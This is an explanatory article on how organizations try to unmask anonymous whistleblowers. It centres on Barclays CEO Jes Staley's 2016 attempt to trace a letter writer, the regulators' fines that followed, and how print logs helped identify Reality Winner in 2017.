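# Cases of organizations unmasking anonymous whistleblowers

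## What it takes to identify an anonymous reporter

An anonymous whistleblower exposes suspected wrongdoing or danger at an organization without giving a name. The complaint may arrive as a letter to the board, a message to a hotline or an internal document in a newspaper. Some organizations investigate who sent the complaint as well as what it alleges. In 2016, the chief executive of the British bank Barclays tried to find out who had written letters about a new hire. In 2017, US investigators traced a leaked intelligence report to Reality Winner, a contractor who had printed it.

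In complaint systems, a "reporter" is the person who makes a report, not a journalist. Identifying an anonymous reporter is largely a process of elimination, because only a limited number of people could have written the report and their employer already holds records on most of them.

### Whistleblowers and leaks

A whistleblower is a person inside or close to an organization who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger, whether internally, to an authority or to the public. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), which sets minimum protections for whistleblowers in member states, covers a broad group that includes contractors, shareholders, trainees, former staff, and job applicants who learned of a breach while applying.

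A leak is any unauthorized release of internal information, whether or not it reveals wrongdoing, so the same act can be both a leak and whistleblowing. First Branch Forecast's *Who Counts as a Whistleblower?* (2014) gives the example of Mark Felt, the FBI official who, as "Deep Throat", secretly helped journalists expose Watergate. Brian Martin, who writes on the suppression of dissent, treats anonymous whistleblowing as another name for "leaking in the public interest".

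The parties fight over the label partly because it affects their reputations. First Branch Forecast observed, in discussing Edward Snowden, who released documents about US surveillance programs, that "leaker" suggests a furtive person with selfish motives. But the label also has legal consequences. Under the directive, people who disclose a breach of EU law in the permitted ways are not liable for breaking a duty of secrecy, even if the material includes trade secrets, so long as they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. Suppose an engineer sends a newspaper a file about a faulty brake. The engineer is probably a protected whistleblower if he or she had already told the employer and the regulator and neither acted in time. If the engineer went to the newspaper first, with no emergency and no good reason to distrust the regulator, the employer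 has a much better chance of treating the file as a stolen secret.

According to the European Union's explanation of its whistleblower directive, a reporter's motive should not affect whether they are protected, though people often use motive to distinguish leakers from whistleblowers. Whether the information is classified can matter, however, because the directive leaves national secrecy rules as they are. In the United States, the broadcaster VOA explained, someone with classified evidence of misconduct must report it through designated secure channels. A person who gives it to the media instead is not legally a whistleblower, even if the misconduct is real.

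The word "unauthorized" is also imprecise. *The Leaky Leviathan* (Pozen, 2013), a study of how the US government handles leaks, argued that many leaks fall in a gray area between full authorization and none. An organization that investigates a leak may find that the source is a senior person who thought they had permission.

### Anonymous and confidential reports

The recipient of an anonymous report does not know who made it, whereas the recipient of a confidential report knows the name but has promised not to reveal it. People often confuse the two, as Transparency International Estonia's *Confidential vs. anonymous reporting* notes. A manager who wants to identify a confidential reporter needs only a breach of that promise, because someone already remembers the name or has it on file. If the report is anonymous, the manager has to infer who made it.

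People can also identify a confidential reporter by inference. Transparency International's *Open, confidential or anonymous reporting?* warns that as more people learn of a report, they may be able to trace it to the reporter from its content. A compliance officer (who checks that an organization follows law and policy) may reveal who made a complaint just by saying that it came from "someone on the night shift who was at Tuesday's meeting". The European Union extends the duty of confidentiality to any information from which the reporter's identity "may be directly or indirectly deduced", and that wording therefore has to be taken literally.

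Anonymity can also make reporters harder to protect. According to Transparency International, some organizations tell staff that anonymous reporters may get less support because no document links them to the disclosure. EU law protects anonymous reporters who are later identified and suffer retaliation, meaning harm done to a person because they reported. It presumes that harm suffered by a reporter is retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise, but the worker must first establish that they made the report. A worker who has successfully stayed anonymous may therefore have to identify themselves to use the law, and the employer can then plausibly say it never knew they were the reporter.

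### The stages of a search

The search for an anonymous reporter may start with an executive whom the report accuses, a security team with standing instructions to pursue leaks, or a lawyer worried about further disclosures. The searchers first draw up a candidate set, the people who could still be the author given what the searchers know. A mailing list often provides the first version. They narrow the set using records, such as the log of who opened or printed a file, or marks in the document itself, and then confront someone.

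The confrontation matters because records usually leave the searchers strongly suspecting a few people, and an interview can lead one of them to confess. The searchers may also confront an innocent person.

The next section uses the Barclays case to examine the decision to look for a reporter. The five sections after it cover ways to narrow the list of possible reporters: access and print records, marks in documents, searches of phones and email, handwriting and writing style, and the contents of the report itself. The individual case descriptions cover confrontations, and a separate section covers the regulators' response.

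### How a candidate set shrinks

Suppose the board of a hypothetical company with 2,000 staff receives an unsigned letter that quotes an internal file about one project. Of the staff, 100 worked on the project, 20 of those opened the file, and 2 of those 20 were in the city shown on the postmark on the day the letter was posted.

| What the searchers learn about the author | Share of the remaining people it fits | People left | Bits supplied |
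|---|---|---|---|
| Works at the company | – | 2,000 | – |
| Worked on the project | 1 in 20 | 100 | 4.3 |
| Opened the file | 1 in 5 | 20 | 2.3 |
| Was in the city of the postmark | 1 in 10 | 2 | 3.3 |

None of these facts is incriminating on its own, but only two people fit all of them. A hundred people worked on the project, and 200 of the 2,000 may well have been in that city.

The last column measures the same process in bits, the unit the digital-rights group EFF uses to explain how pieces of information can together identify a person. One bit halves the number of possibilities, and a fact that fits a fraction *p* of the people supplies −log₂ *p* bits. Picking one person out of 2,000 takes log₂ 2,000, or about 11 bits. The three facts supply about 10, which leaves two people, and telling them apart takes one more bit.

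EFF calculates that it takes about 33 bits of information to identify one person among everyone on Earth. A letter that could only have come from inside the company reveals about 22 of those bits before anyone checks a log. Reporters in small workplaces are even easier to identify. The directive requires private firms with 50 or more workers to set up internal reporting channels. In a firm of 50, identifying a reporter takes less than 6 bits, and the project and file alone would supply 6.6.

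Multiplying company-wide fractions, or adding up their bits, assumes that the facts are independent. In EFF's example, learning that a stranger is a Capricorn normally gives 3.58 bits of information, but it gives none to someone who already knows the stranger's birthday, and 1.63 bits to someone who knows only that the birthday falls in December. The same applies to the postmark. If one in 10 of all staff were in the city, but the whole project team has its office there, all 20 people who opened the file remain in the set and the postmark adds nothing. If only half of the 20 were there, 10 remain. Searchers with full records can avoid the error by comparing lists of names, but those with only rough percentages may wrongly think they have identified someone.

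A worse mistake is to rule people out using a fact that isn't true of the author. The author may have read a copy that a colleague printed and left on a desk, or had a sister post the letter. The process of elimination still leaves two people, but neither is the author. The count doesn't reveal the error, and a suspect's denial sounds the same whether or not it is true.

### Why organizations search, and why reporters hide

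Organizations sometimes have good reasons to search for the source of a leak. An employee who copies designs for a competitor harms the company without exposing any wrongdoing, and the company needs to know how the designs got out. Leaking unpublished financial results or merger plans is also harmful in itself, since anyone who sees them early can trade on them. But an organization can describe almost any embarrassing document as a secret.

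Organizations also say they need to stop malicious accusations. A false charge can wreck a career, and the European Union requires member states to penalize people who knowingly report false information. But an employer can't know that a claim is malicious until it investigates, which it can often do without the reporter's name.

It is hard to say how often anonymous claims are wrong. The best numbers come from NAVEX, a company that sells hotline software. Its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports to 4,052 organizations in 2025. At the median organization, investigators at least partly confirmed half of the named reports but only about a third of the anonymous ones. NAVEX leaves out cases with too little information to decide, so a lack of detail in anonymous reports probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The unconfirmed reports include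 both honest mistakes and lies, which the figures don't separate.

A more modest reason to identify a reporter is that investigators have questions. Transparency International Estonia points out that it is usually impossible to contact an anonymous reporter later, and that is certainly true of someone who sends an unsigned letter. Hotline software has changed this somewhat, because an anonymous reporter can log back in and read messages. NAVEX found that at the median organization in 2025, reporters returned at least once to 31% of anonymous reports, up from 26% a year earlier. Gregory Keating of the employment law firm Littler, in Corporate Compliance Insights' *Increased Anonymous Reporting is a Signal Compliance Leaders Cannot Ignore*, suggests also offering reporters a meeting with an independent investigator while they stay anonymous. These arrangements weaken the case for unmasking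 someone just to ask them questions, but they don't remove it, since most anonymous reporters never come back.

A search for a leaker can also deter others, even if it finds nobody. When the US Justice Department charged the intelligence analyst Henry Kyle Frese in 2019 with leaking to two journalists, it stressed that it hoped to deter others, according to The Intercept (2021). The Intercept described the wider crackdown as an effort to make people afraid of talking to the press.

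Reporters mostly fear for their jobs. The European Union says they need legal protection because workers depend economically on their employers, and it forbids retaliation such as dismissal, poor references, industry blacklisting and psychiatric referrals. At the median organization in NAVEX's data, 55% of reports in 2025 were anonymous. Keating attributes this to growing fear and expects anonymous reporting to keep rising, though NAVEX's median has barely changed since 2022.

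There is little good evidence on whether the fear is justified. Organizations in the NAVEX data upheld only 16% of retaliation complaints in 2025, far below the rate for reports in general. Many of the complaints may have been unfounded, or employers may judge their own managers leniently. A worker deciding whether to sign a report can't tell which, and has reason to doubt that a retaliation complaint would succeed. Martin thinks that official protection often fails and that workers would do better to learn how to disclose anonymously. He has a point, at least about timing, because anonymity prevents the damage if it holds, while legal remedies mostly arrive afterward.

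### Which searches become public

The known cases are a skewed sample, mainly searches that ended in court, drew in a regulator or angered someone enough to go to the press. A company that quietly identifies a reporter and agrees on a departure has no reason to announce it, and the reporter may have signed a confidentiality agreement. A company that gives up the search has even less to announce.

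*FBI Found 14 Intel Leak Suspects in Past 5 Years* (Aftergood, 2010) gives official figures on US intelligence leaks from 2005 to 2009. Such figures are rare, and these include leaks for which no suspect was identified. Intelligence agencies referred 183 leaks to the Justice Department. The FBI opened 26 investigations, some perhaps on its own initiative, and identified 14 suspects. Most of the referred leaks therefore led to no FBI investigation, and the FBI identified about one suspect for every two investigations it opened.

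Very few of these people ever went to court. Pozen counted roughly a dozen prosecutions for leaks to the media in the 96 years after Congress passed the Espionage Act in 1917. The FBI found more suspects than that in five years. Pozen doubted that the number of prosecutions is small because leakers are hard to catch, since officials find leaks useful and often prefer to tolerate them. A low rate of identification may therefore reflect officials' lack of interest as much as leakers' skill at hiding.

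Searches by private employers are even harder to study, because a firm that searches its own logs doesn't have to refer the matter to anyone. The documented cases are good evidence of what a method can do when an organization is determined to use it, but they are not enough to estimate how often searches succeed or how many reporters were identified without ever finding out.

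## Who orders the search: Barclays in 2016

Jes Staley, the Barclays chief executive who ordered the search, was also a subject of the complaint. An American banker who had spent most of his career at JPMorgan, he became chief executive in December 2015. Less than seven months later, he told the bank's security staff to find out who had written to the board about an executive he had recruited.

Three regulators investigated what followed. Two were from the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms behave, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), a part of the Bank of England that supervises whether they are financially sound. The third was the New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS), since Barclays has a branch in the state. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2018), which accompanied its fine on Staley, gives the fullest chronology, and the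 PRA's *Final Notice* (2018) matches it almost word for word. Staley settled with both, so no tribunal tested their version of events.

### Two letters

On 21 June 2016 a Barclays board member received a letter from "John Q. Public", who claimed to represent a long-term institutional shareholder. The writer copied it to other directors but not to Staley. The letter concerned a new hire, whom the UK regulators call Employee A. The writer raised personal matters about him, questioned how the bank had recruited him, and criticized Staley's part in dealing with those matters at a previous employer. The regulators took no position on whether the allegations about Employee A were accurate.

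The letter reached Group Compliance the same day. Its investigations and whistleblowing team decided which reports counted as whistleblowing, and it opened a case. Staley didn't know this. By 23 June he had a copy of the letter, and two senior colleagues had asked him to speak to the board about it. He told the directors that the personal issues were old, that he hadn't made the hiring decision, and that he still thought Employee A a good hire. That day he also emailed the letter to a friend outside the bank, and three days later he discussed it with another. Both had once worked with him and Employee A, and he wanted them to support Employee A if the letter became public.

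A second letter, with similar complaints about Employee A, arrived at the bank's New York office on 24 June. The writers described themselves as a group of Barclays employees. *NYDFS fines Barclays US$15 million for Staley's pursuit of informant* (Hamblin, 2019) reports that they signed it "Concerned FIGers", after the Financial Institutions Group, the division that Employee A had joined. If the signature was honest, it narrowed the possible writers to the staff of one division. Barclays had more than 100,000 employees in total, according to KYC360's *New lessons from the Barclays whistleblowing case*.

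### The first attempt

Staley knew about both letters by 28 June. He thought a former colleague from his previous employer had probably written the first and that the same people had probably written the second. He suspected a campaign against Employee A and the bank. Hiring senior people from competitors was an important part of his strategy, and he worried that letters like these would make it harder. In the FCA's account, he wanted to stop the campaign by finding out who was sending the letters and proving that they were not whistleblowing.

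He asked Group Security, which investigated threats to the bank, to get the first letter from the human resources department and find out who wrote it. He did not pursue the second letter, because its writers said they were employees and the whistleblowing policy might protect them. Group Security warned colleagues in the United States that they might have to examine a letter and an envelope, and asked what their contacts could do to trace a sender.

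The next day Staley and his chief of staff met the bank's head of compliance, its general counsel and its human resources director. Staley was told that the letters might count as whistleblowing, that he should stay out of the matter if they did, and that he should not try to identify the authors. He was frustrated but accepted the advice. The whistleblowing team separately told Security that tracing the author of an anonymous letter was unacceptable, and Security told its American colleagues to stop.

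### The misread call

On 5 July Staley received the whistleblowing team's monthly report, which listed two linked cases about an anonymous letter. Two days later his office asked the team whether it was treating the letters as whistleblowing, and the team said it was. Neither Staley nor his office remembers whether anyone passed this answer on to him.

On 8 July Compliance told Staley by phone that it had not formally finished its investigation, but that the allegations about the recruitment process appeared to be unsubstantiated. Staley took this to mean that the bank no longer regarded the first letter as whistleblowing, and that he could now decide, as chief executive, what to do about it. He did not check this with Compliance or mention that he planned to resume the search.

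Compliance also told Staley on this call that it would not search for the author in a case like this. This detail is in the FCA's chronology but not in the summary at the front of its notice. It makes the misunderstanding harder to explain, but Staley may have thought the statement applied only to Compliance. He does not remember the details of the call.

### The envelope

On 11 July Staley told Security he had received clearance to look for the author of the first letter. He told nobody in Compliance, Legal or human resources, and none of his fellow directors. The next day his office sent Security a copy of the envelope. Security arranged for the original to go to a Barclays employee in the United States, who took it to contacts there. On 27 July the contacts reported the date, time, place and price of the postage.

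These facts alone do little to narrow the list of possible authors, because a bank has no record of who was in a particular post office on a particular afternoon. But if the post office has a camera, a searcher can use the exact time to find the right part of the recording. Security tried to get the video. Staley texted on 2 August to ask how the search was going, and on 3 August Security told him that it could not obtain the footage or identify the author. He then asked whether the bank had any way to reply to the author. Security told him on 5 August that it did not, and the FCA found no later messages between them about the search.

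Nobody ever identified the author. The search got far for one that began with an unsigned letter, but it failed because a single recording was unavailable. If Staley was wrong about the former colleague, the person in that recording might have been one of his own employees.

On 28 July, the day after the postage details arrived, Staley attended a board meeting that approved new terms of reference for the bank's audit committee. The committee now had to make sure the bank could handle whistleblowing "by any person", including anonymous disclosures.

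According to Barclays, the board learned of the search in early 2017 after an employee raised a concern about, among other things, the adequacy of the bank's whistleblowing procedures. The board hired the law firm Simmons & Simmons to investigate and notified the regulators in March. The board concluded that Staley had "honestly, but mistakenly" believed he was allowed to identify the author. He apologized to the board, and on 7 April the two UK regulators opened their own investigations.

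### Conflict of interest

The letter criticized Staley personally, and he was a key witness to some of what it alleged. The FCA concluded that he should have recognized the conflict of interest, stayed out of the investigation, and done nothing that could look like pressure on the author to withdraw the complaint or not repeat it.

Staley may have meant well, but he had a conflict of interest. He thought that someone was trying to "assassinate" Employee A's character and that the bank had a duty to protect its staff, and KYC360 describes his actions as a genuine attempt to protect a friend. By the time he finished reading the first letter, he had decided that it was false and malicious, although he also believed that some of its older allegations about Employee A were correct. He had known of some of those allegations at his previous employer. An investigator with no stake in the answer would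 have more easily noticed that these beliefs were hard to reconcile.

A chief executive's conflict of interest is also harder to contain than a junior manager's, because almost everyone who might refuse the order works for him. Only the board could overrule Staley, and the DFS criticized it for not doing more. According to KYC360, the DFS faulted directors for failing to make sure he had no further part in the investigation after they discussed the letter with him. It did not object to the discussion itself, since he was entitled to answer the allegations in the letter.

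According to *New York Issues Whistleblower Guidance to All DFS-Regulated Institutions* (Cooley and Robinson, 2019), the DFS found the bank's policies suitable except that they gave too little guidance on complaints about senior managers that might also reach a senior manager or director. John Q. Public's letter was such a complaint. It should have gone straight to the whistleblowing team, but nobody immediately recognized it as a whistleblower's complaint, and it circulated among senior executives, including one it accused. Barclays later adopted procedures to avoid passing a report up to the person it is about.

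### Protection that depended on who the author was

Barclays' whistleblowing policy protected its employees and other workers. The FCA agreed with Staley that the policy did not then cover outsiders. Since John Q. Public claimed to speak for a shareholder, Staley reasoned that the policy did not apply and that he was free to try to identify the writer.

This reasoning is flawed because the bank could not be certain that the author was an outsider without identifying them. An employee who fears the bank has an obvious reason to pose as a shareholder, and if the author turned out to be an employee, the bank would already have done what the policy existed to prevent. The whistleblowing team had seen this problem and investigated internal and external reports in the same way, partly because it could not reliably tell them apart.

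The second letter should have made the risk plain to Staley. He accepted that the policy might protect the people who wrote that letter, and he thought they had probably written the first one. If he was right, tracing the first letter would have identified the people he had decided to leave alone. The FCA thought Compliance would have pointed this out if he had asked.

From 7 September 2016, about a month after the search ended, new UK rules required banks to handle concerns from any person, not just workers. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018), Andrew Bailey, then the FCA's chief executive, called the old distinction a "technicality" that no longer existed. But the distinction mattered a good deal to Staley's defense because it gave him a respectable reason to think the first letter was not whistleblowing.

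### The exception for malicious reports

The policy protected an anonymous whistleblower's identity, with one exception. If the whistleblowing team found that the allegations were false and made maliciously, the bank could try to identify and discipline the author. In practice, Compliance decided whether the exception applied and directed any search that followed.

A finding that an allegation is unsubstantiated doesn't meet this test, because it means only that investigators could not confirm the allegation, not that they showed it to be false. Even a false allegation can be an honest mistake. On 8 July Compliance had only a provisional view that one part of the letters was "unsubstantiated". The exception still required findings that the allegations were false and that they were not an honest mistake, and Staley had no authority to make either finding.

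Malice depends on what the author knew and wanted, so it is especially hard to establish when nobody knows who the author is. It therefore matters a great deal who interprets the exception, because under a strict interpretation it would seldom apply until a search had already identified the author, while a loose one would let a bank pursue anyone whose complaint failed.

Bailey gave MPs a similar answer when committee member Charlie Elphicke asked what should happen to someone who makes nasty false allegations just to do damage. Bailey replied that nobody can say on the first day that a report is obviously malicious. Only a review can show that, he said, and independent people should carry it out, "not the chief executive". He thought Staley was clearly at fault on this last point. Charles Randell, the FCA's chairman, wanted every investigation to begin by assuming good faith: "If in doubt,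 treat as whistleblowing". He admitted that this would be very unpleasant for an innocent person accused in a report.

An independent investigation can still help that person. By mid-September 2016, the whistleblowing team had concluded, without knowing who wrote either letter, that the allegations in both were unsubstantiated and that there was "nothing untoward" in the bank's conduct.

### The unchecked clearance and the missing records

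When Staley told Security on 11 July that he had clearance, Security already knew that the whistleblowing team objected to tracing anonymous authors. According to Hamblin's account of the New York order, the head of that team had also told the head of security to do nothing more without express approval from Compliance. A call to Compliance would have ended the search, but Security relied on the chief executive's word.

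The chief of staff had attended the meeting on 29 June and had since learned that the whistleblowing team was treating the letters as formal cases. According to KYC360, the DFS found it surprising that he or she neither objected when Staley announced his plan nor asked Compliance or the general counsel whether they had approved it.

Cooley and Robinson note that nobody documented the warning of 29 June or the later warning from the whistleblowing team. According to the FCA, Compliance recorded after the call of 8 July that it had updated Staley and that there were no follow-up issues or concerns. The two accounts may be compatible, since someone can record that a call took place and leave out the advice. But three days before the search resumed, the only note on file contained nothing to suggest that Staley needed watching. Staley also made no formal record of the call or of his reasons for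 instructing Security again.

This mattered because the regulators later had to decide whether Staley had misunderstood his colleagues or ignored them, and the evidence for the most important conversation was people's memories of it. A two-line email telling him that the letters were whistleblowing cases and that he must not try to find out who wrote them would probably have prevented the misunderstanding. If he had gone ahead anyway, he could not have claimed that he misunderstood.

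### What New York added

The UK notices mention only "contacts in the US" when describing how Barclays obtained the postage details. Barclays had acknowledged help from a US law enforcement agency, according to POGO's *Financial Sector Whistleblower Safeguards*. The New York order identified the agency as the US Postal Inspection Service, which investigates crimes involving the mail. Barclays security had enlisted a cybersecurity analyst whom the bank had temporarily assigned to an outside organization whose members included law enforcement agents, and the analyst approached a postal inspector.

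Hamblin reports that the inspector was told the letter was "a threat to the bank" and involved "potential criminal activity". Nobody told the inspector that the letter was about an executive's hiring, that the bank faced no imminent threat, or that there was no evidence of a crime. A private employer cannot normally get a post office to say who bought which stamps, so the search depended on this description. The use of that description is perhaps the most troubling fact in the case, and the UK regulators left it out of their notices. The accounts of the New York order do not show that Staley knew what the analyst had told the inspector.

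The UK and New York accounts differ on several other points.

| Point | UK notices | New York order, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Letters that Staley wanted to trace | The first only | Both |
| Security after colleagues first objected | Stopped, having taken no specific steps | The head of security pressed on at first |
| What Staley heard in the July call | The hiring allegations appeared unsubstantiated, and Compliance would not try to identify the author in such a case | The letters were whistleblowing, no exception applied, and he should not try to identify the authors |
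| Date of the call | 8 July | 9 July, according to KYC360 |

The contents of the July call matter most. According to Hamblin, the head of the whistleblowing team came away thinking that Staley had agreed not to look for the authors. If the warning was that clear, it is hard to see how Staley could have taken it for permission. The UK regulators' account came out of a settlement with Staley, while the DFS's came out of a settlement with the bank. That may explain some of the difference, since the bank had less reason than Staley to insist that he was confused.

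The DFS also edited its own public statement about three hours after publishing it, according to Bloomberg's *Details of Staley Allegations Are Revealed, Then Deleted, by DFS*. The agency removed a passage repeating the whistleblower's allegations about Staley's departure from JPMorgan and softened its account of Staley's motives. The first version described him as protecting Employee A from "unwanted and unfair publicity", and the second from a "personal attack". The DFS declined to comment on the changes.

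The DFS also faulted the bank's training. Barclays required its staff to take annual training on whistleblowing but exempted its most senior managers and its directors, the people who received the John Q. Public letter and failed to recognize what it was. KYC360 adds that one senior, influential member of staff had let it be known in parts of the bank that anonymous complainants did not deserve a hearing. City AM's *Barclays fined $15m by US authorities over whistleblower unmasking scandal* reported that Maria Vullo of the DFS thought Staley had created an atmosphere in which employees "might doubt that it was safe" to raise concerns.

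### The fines and the reporting duties

Some laws forbid attempts to identify a whistleblower, but the UK regulators used Individual Conduct Rule 2, a general rule that requires people in regulated firms to act with due skill, care and diligence. The case against Staley was the first that the FCA and PRA brought under the Senior Managers Regime, which took effect in March 2016 and was meant to make top executives personally accountable.

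The FCA sets such fines by formula, starting with the person's income from the job. Staley had been at Barclays for less than a year, so it scaled his pay up to a 12-month equivalent of £4,589,048.62. The FCA then takes 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of that income, depending on how serious the misconduct was. It chose 10% for Staley. His prominence counted against him, but he had made no profit, had caused little or no loss to customers or investors, and had acted negligently rather than deliberately or recklessly. The FCA decided that his clean record canceled out the many warnings about whistleblowing that regulators had published beforehand, and it saw no need to add anything for deterrence. He then received a 30% discount for settling early.

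The PRA followed similar steps and reached the same percentage. The two fines differ by £30 because the PRA rounded before applying the discount and the FCA rounded afterward.

| | FCA | PRA |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant income | £4,589,048.62 | £4,589,048.62 |
| 10% of income | £458,904.86 | £458,900 (rounded) |
| After 30% discount | £321,233.40 | £321,230 |
| Fine | £321,200 (rounded) | £321,230 |

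Together the fines come to £642,430, or about 14% of a year's income. Barclays also cut Staley's 2016 pay by £500,000 (White and Jones, 2018, *Barclays CEO fined $1.5 million for trying to unmask whistleblower*). He kept his job, but the fines and the pay cut cost him about £1.14 million in total.

The UK regulators required Barclays to report to them on its whistleblowing cases for each of the years 2018, 2019 and 2020, but did not fine the bank. The terms are in Barclays' *Voluntary Application for Imposition of Requirements*. The bank had discussed the conditions with the regulators before applying for them. Each report had to state how many whistleblowing cases involved senior managers or directors, how often the bank had tried to identify an anonymous whistleblower, and how many people had complained of retaliation. For each attempt to identify someone, the bank had to show how it had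 followed its own policy. The director or manager responsible for whistleblowing had to sign a statement that the report was complete and that all directors and senior managers had taken the training.

The PRA's *Written Notice* (2018) explains why this seemed necessary although Barclays had already tightened its procedures. The accounting firm Deloitte had reviewed the bank's whistleblowing policies for it and found them detailed, with some room for improvement. The law firm Clifford Chance had reviewed how the security office ran investigations and dealt with law enforcement. But Staley had been able to order a search even though the old policy looked good in writing. The PRA thought that it takes time to show that new procedures work, and that the events of 2016 might do lasting harm to the bank's whistleblowing culture.

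New York's DFS treated the bank more harshly, fining Barclays and its New York branch $15 million in December 2018. Orrick's *NYDFS fines international bank $15 million after whistleblower investigation* (2018) lists two violations: the bank failed to govern its whistleblowing program effectively, and it did not report the misconduct to the DFS as soon as it discovered it. The DFS also required a written plan for improvement and a report on all whistleblower complaints since January 2017, including any attempts to identify the people who made them.

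### The dispute over leniency

Much of the criticism came in April 2018, after Barclays announced that Staley would be fined but could keep his job, and before the regulators had published their reasons. Bloomberg's *For Critics, FCA Fails Test by Giving Barclays CEO Staley a Pass* (2018) quoted several lawyers. Mary Inman, who represents whistleblowers, accused the FCA of a weak response to "willful flouting" of the rules. Erika Kelton, another whistleblowers' lawyer, called the outcome a victory for executives who tolerate no challenge. Nicholas Querée of the law firm Peters & Peters was more sympathetic to the regulators, since he thought the bank's importance made anything other than a fine unlikely. But he concluded that an executive could use his position to hunt for a whistleblower and still "remain in a regulated post."

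In June Elphicke put the charge to Bailey by comparing Staley with Jonathan Burrows, whom the FCA had banned from the industry for life for dodging train fares. Bailey hadn't been at the FCA when it banned Burrows and would not defend the details of that case, but he explained how the FCA had decided about Staley. He said dishonesty would have ended Staley's career. The FCA asked whether Staley had concealed what he was doing and whether he had kept it up, and found that he had done neither. It found him negligent, "stupid and grossly wrong", but it also found a genuine misunderstanding about the first letter. Bailey said the FCA had discussed the case internally at great length and taken a lot of legal advice.

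Staley did not hide the search from Security or from his own office, but he did not tell the people who had advised him against it. He kept it up, with a break, for more than five weeks. The PRA put his conduct at the lower end of the scale partly because he had accepted his colleagues' advice to stop. He did accept it on 29 June, but he resumed the search 12 days later.

Bailey's choice between negligence and dishonesty also leaves out recklessness, which lies between them. Under the test set out by the Upper Tribunal in *Staley v FCA* (2025), a later case between the same parties, a person can lack integrity without being dishonest, for instance by acting recklessly. That means knowingly taking a risk that is unreasonable in the circumstances as the person understands them. The tribunal cited a 2014 ruling that a person can also lack integrity by being reckless about the truth of statements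 others will rely on. Critics could have built a serious case on this. Staley knew from the June meeting that tracing anonymous letters was sensitive and risky, and he told Security that he had clearance without asking Compliance whether he did.

The counterargument rests on the last part of the test. If Staley really believed that Compliance had stopped treating the letter as whistleblowing, he would have seen much less risk, and his failure to check was more careless than reckless. The FCA accepted this and found no breach of the rule on integrity. With no record of the call, it would have struggled to prove otherwise. A ban would probably have led to a legal challenge, and Bloomberg pointed out that the FCA would then have had to show that he lacked integrity.

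The decision also made a large difference to the fine. Recklessness can move a breach up the FCA's scale, and at 30% of income the FCA's share alone would have been about £1.38 million before any discount. The critics have a stronger case here than on the ban. Even for negligence, 10% was low, since the only lower level was zero. The PRA acknowledged that finding the author would have badly damaged the whistleblowing culture and might have deterred others. Staley deserves no credit for avoiding that harm, because he stopped only when Security could not get the video.

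The FCA later decided to ban Staley from senior roles in finance over misleading statements about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, and the Upper Tribunal upheld the decision in 2025.

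## Access and print records: Reality Winner and later cases

Barclays never found out who wrote the John Q. Public letter, partly because the bank had no record of who posted it. A person who leaks an internal file is usually easier to trace, because they first have to open it on a system the employer runs and monitors.

### What the records contain

An access record is a log of which account opened, printed, copied or sent a file, and when. Ordinary offices keep such logs too. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, which advises journalists on digital security, says Google Workspace and Microsoft 365 both provide them to administrators.

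According to The Intercept's *FBI's Washington Post Investigation Shows How Your Printer Can Snitch on You* (2026), workplace printers normally record the name of each file and the user who printed it. Some print-management software also stores an image of every page. PaperCut, one such product, has an archive feature that lets administrators browse everything staff print or scan and decide how long to keep the copies. Staff may not know that the feature is switched on.

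A searcher with several logs looks for names that appear in all of them. Access logs show only who could have leaked a file, while print logs show who had a copy to carry out of the building. Contact with the outlet that published the file is often the most direct evidence of the leak that a log contains. A searcher who ignores the publication date will fill the candidate set with curious colleagues who looked up the file after it was in the news.

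### The six people who printed Winner's report

Reality Winner was 25 and had worked at a US government facility in Georgia for less than three months when she printed a top-secret report on 9 May 2017. The report, issued by the National Security Agency (NSA) on 5 May, concerned Russian hacking related to the 2016 presidential election. A few days after printing it, she mailed it to the news site The Intercept.

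On 30 May The Intercept contacted the NSA about a forthcoming story and gave the agency a copy of the document. The NSA confirmed that the document was genuine and told the FBI on 1 June. FBI agent Justin Garrick questioned Winner at her home on 3 June, and she confessed. Garrick described these events in an affidavit sworn on 5 June (Garrick, 2017, *Criminal Complaint*). The Intercept published its story that day, and the Justice Department announced the arrest within an hour.

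The NSA first examined The Intercept's copy of the report. Its pages appeared to be creased, which suggested that someone had printed the report and carried it out by hand. The agency then checked who had accessed the report since 5 May and found that six people had printed it. It audited the desk computers of all six and found email contact with The Intercept only for Winner.

Garrick doesn't give the number of people who had opened the report, so we can't tell how much the creases narrowed the search. But because of the creases, the NSA knew to rely on the print log. If the source had photographed a screen or copied out the text by hand, the list of people who printed the report might not have included the source. Narrowing the six people on that list to one then took only about 2.6 bits of information, which the emails supplied.

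Those emails were weaker evidence than they seem, because they had nothing to do with the leak. In a separate search warrant application, the FBI described them as messages from late March, more than a month before the report existed. Winner had used her personal account to ask for a podcast transcript. She did leak the report, but if one of the other five had mailed it and never written to The Intercept, the same records would have pointed to Winner. The case became much stronger when she confessed that she had deliberately found and printed the report without needing it for her work, taken it out of the office and mailed it from Augusta.

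Winner sent the document by post, but some news reports wrongly said she had emailed it. The mistake is understandable, because early coverage focused on her emails. Nieman Lab, for instance, noted that she had ignored The Intercept's advice to sources not to make contact from work.

Garrick's affidavit never mentions the yellow tracking dots that are also commonly said to have given Winner away. Many color laser printers add these tiny dots to a page, and outside experts found them in the scans that The Intercept published. Hackett (2017), in *How the Feds Nabbed Suspected NSA Leaker Reality Winner*, judged that the traces on her work computer were a far bigger giveaway.

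### What The Intercept gave away

The Intercept said at first that it had received the document "completely anonymously" and did not know who had sent it. It also warned readers that the FBI's account was unproven and served the government's agenda. Even if The Intercept did not know the source's name, it could still pass on facts that helped others identify the source.

The Intercept gave away identifying details at least twice. The copy it gave the NSA showed the creases, and according to the FBI's search-warrant application, one of its reporters told a government contractor that the envelope had an Augusta postmark. A postmark had been of little use to Barclays, but the NSA could do much more with one because it had six names and a record of where each person worked.

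Barton Gellman, who had reported on Edward Snowden's documents, called The Intercept's handling of the report a "catastrophic failure of source protection". In July 2017 The Intercept's editor-in-chief, Betsy Reed, acknowledged that its practices had fallen short of its standards for protecting anonymous sources. Its parent company said it would help pay for Winner's defense.

Critics were right that The Intercept should have retyped the text, which would have hidden the creases, but it is less clear that this would have saved Winner. The NSA would have had to start with everyone who had opened the report. Winner would still have been on that list, and her emails would still have been on her computer. But the list would perhaps have been much longer, and a longer list would probably have included other people with some link to the press, so the FBI might not have found her in two days.

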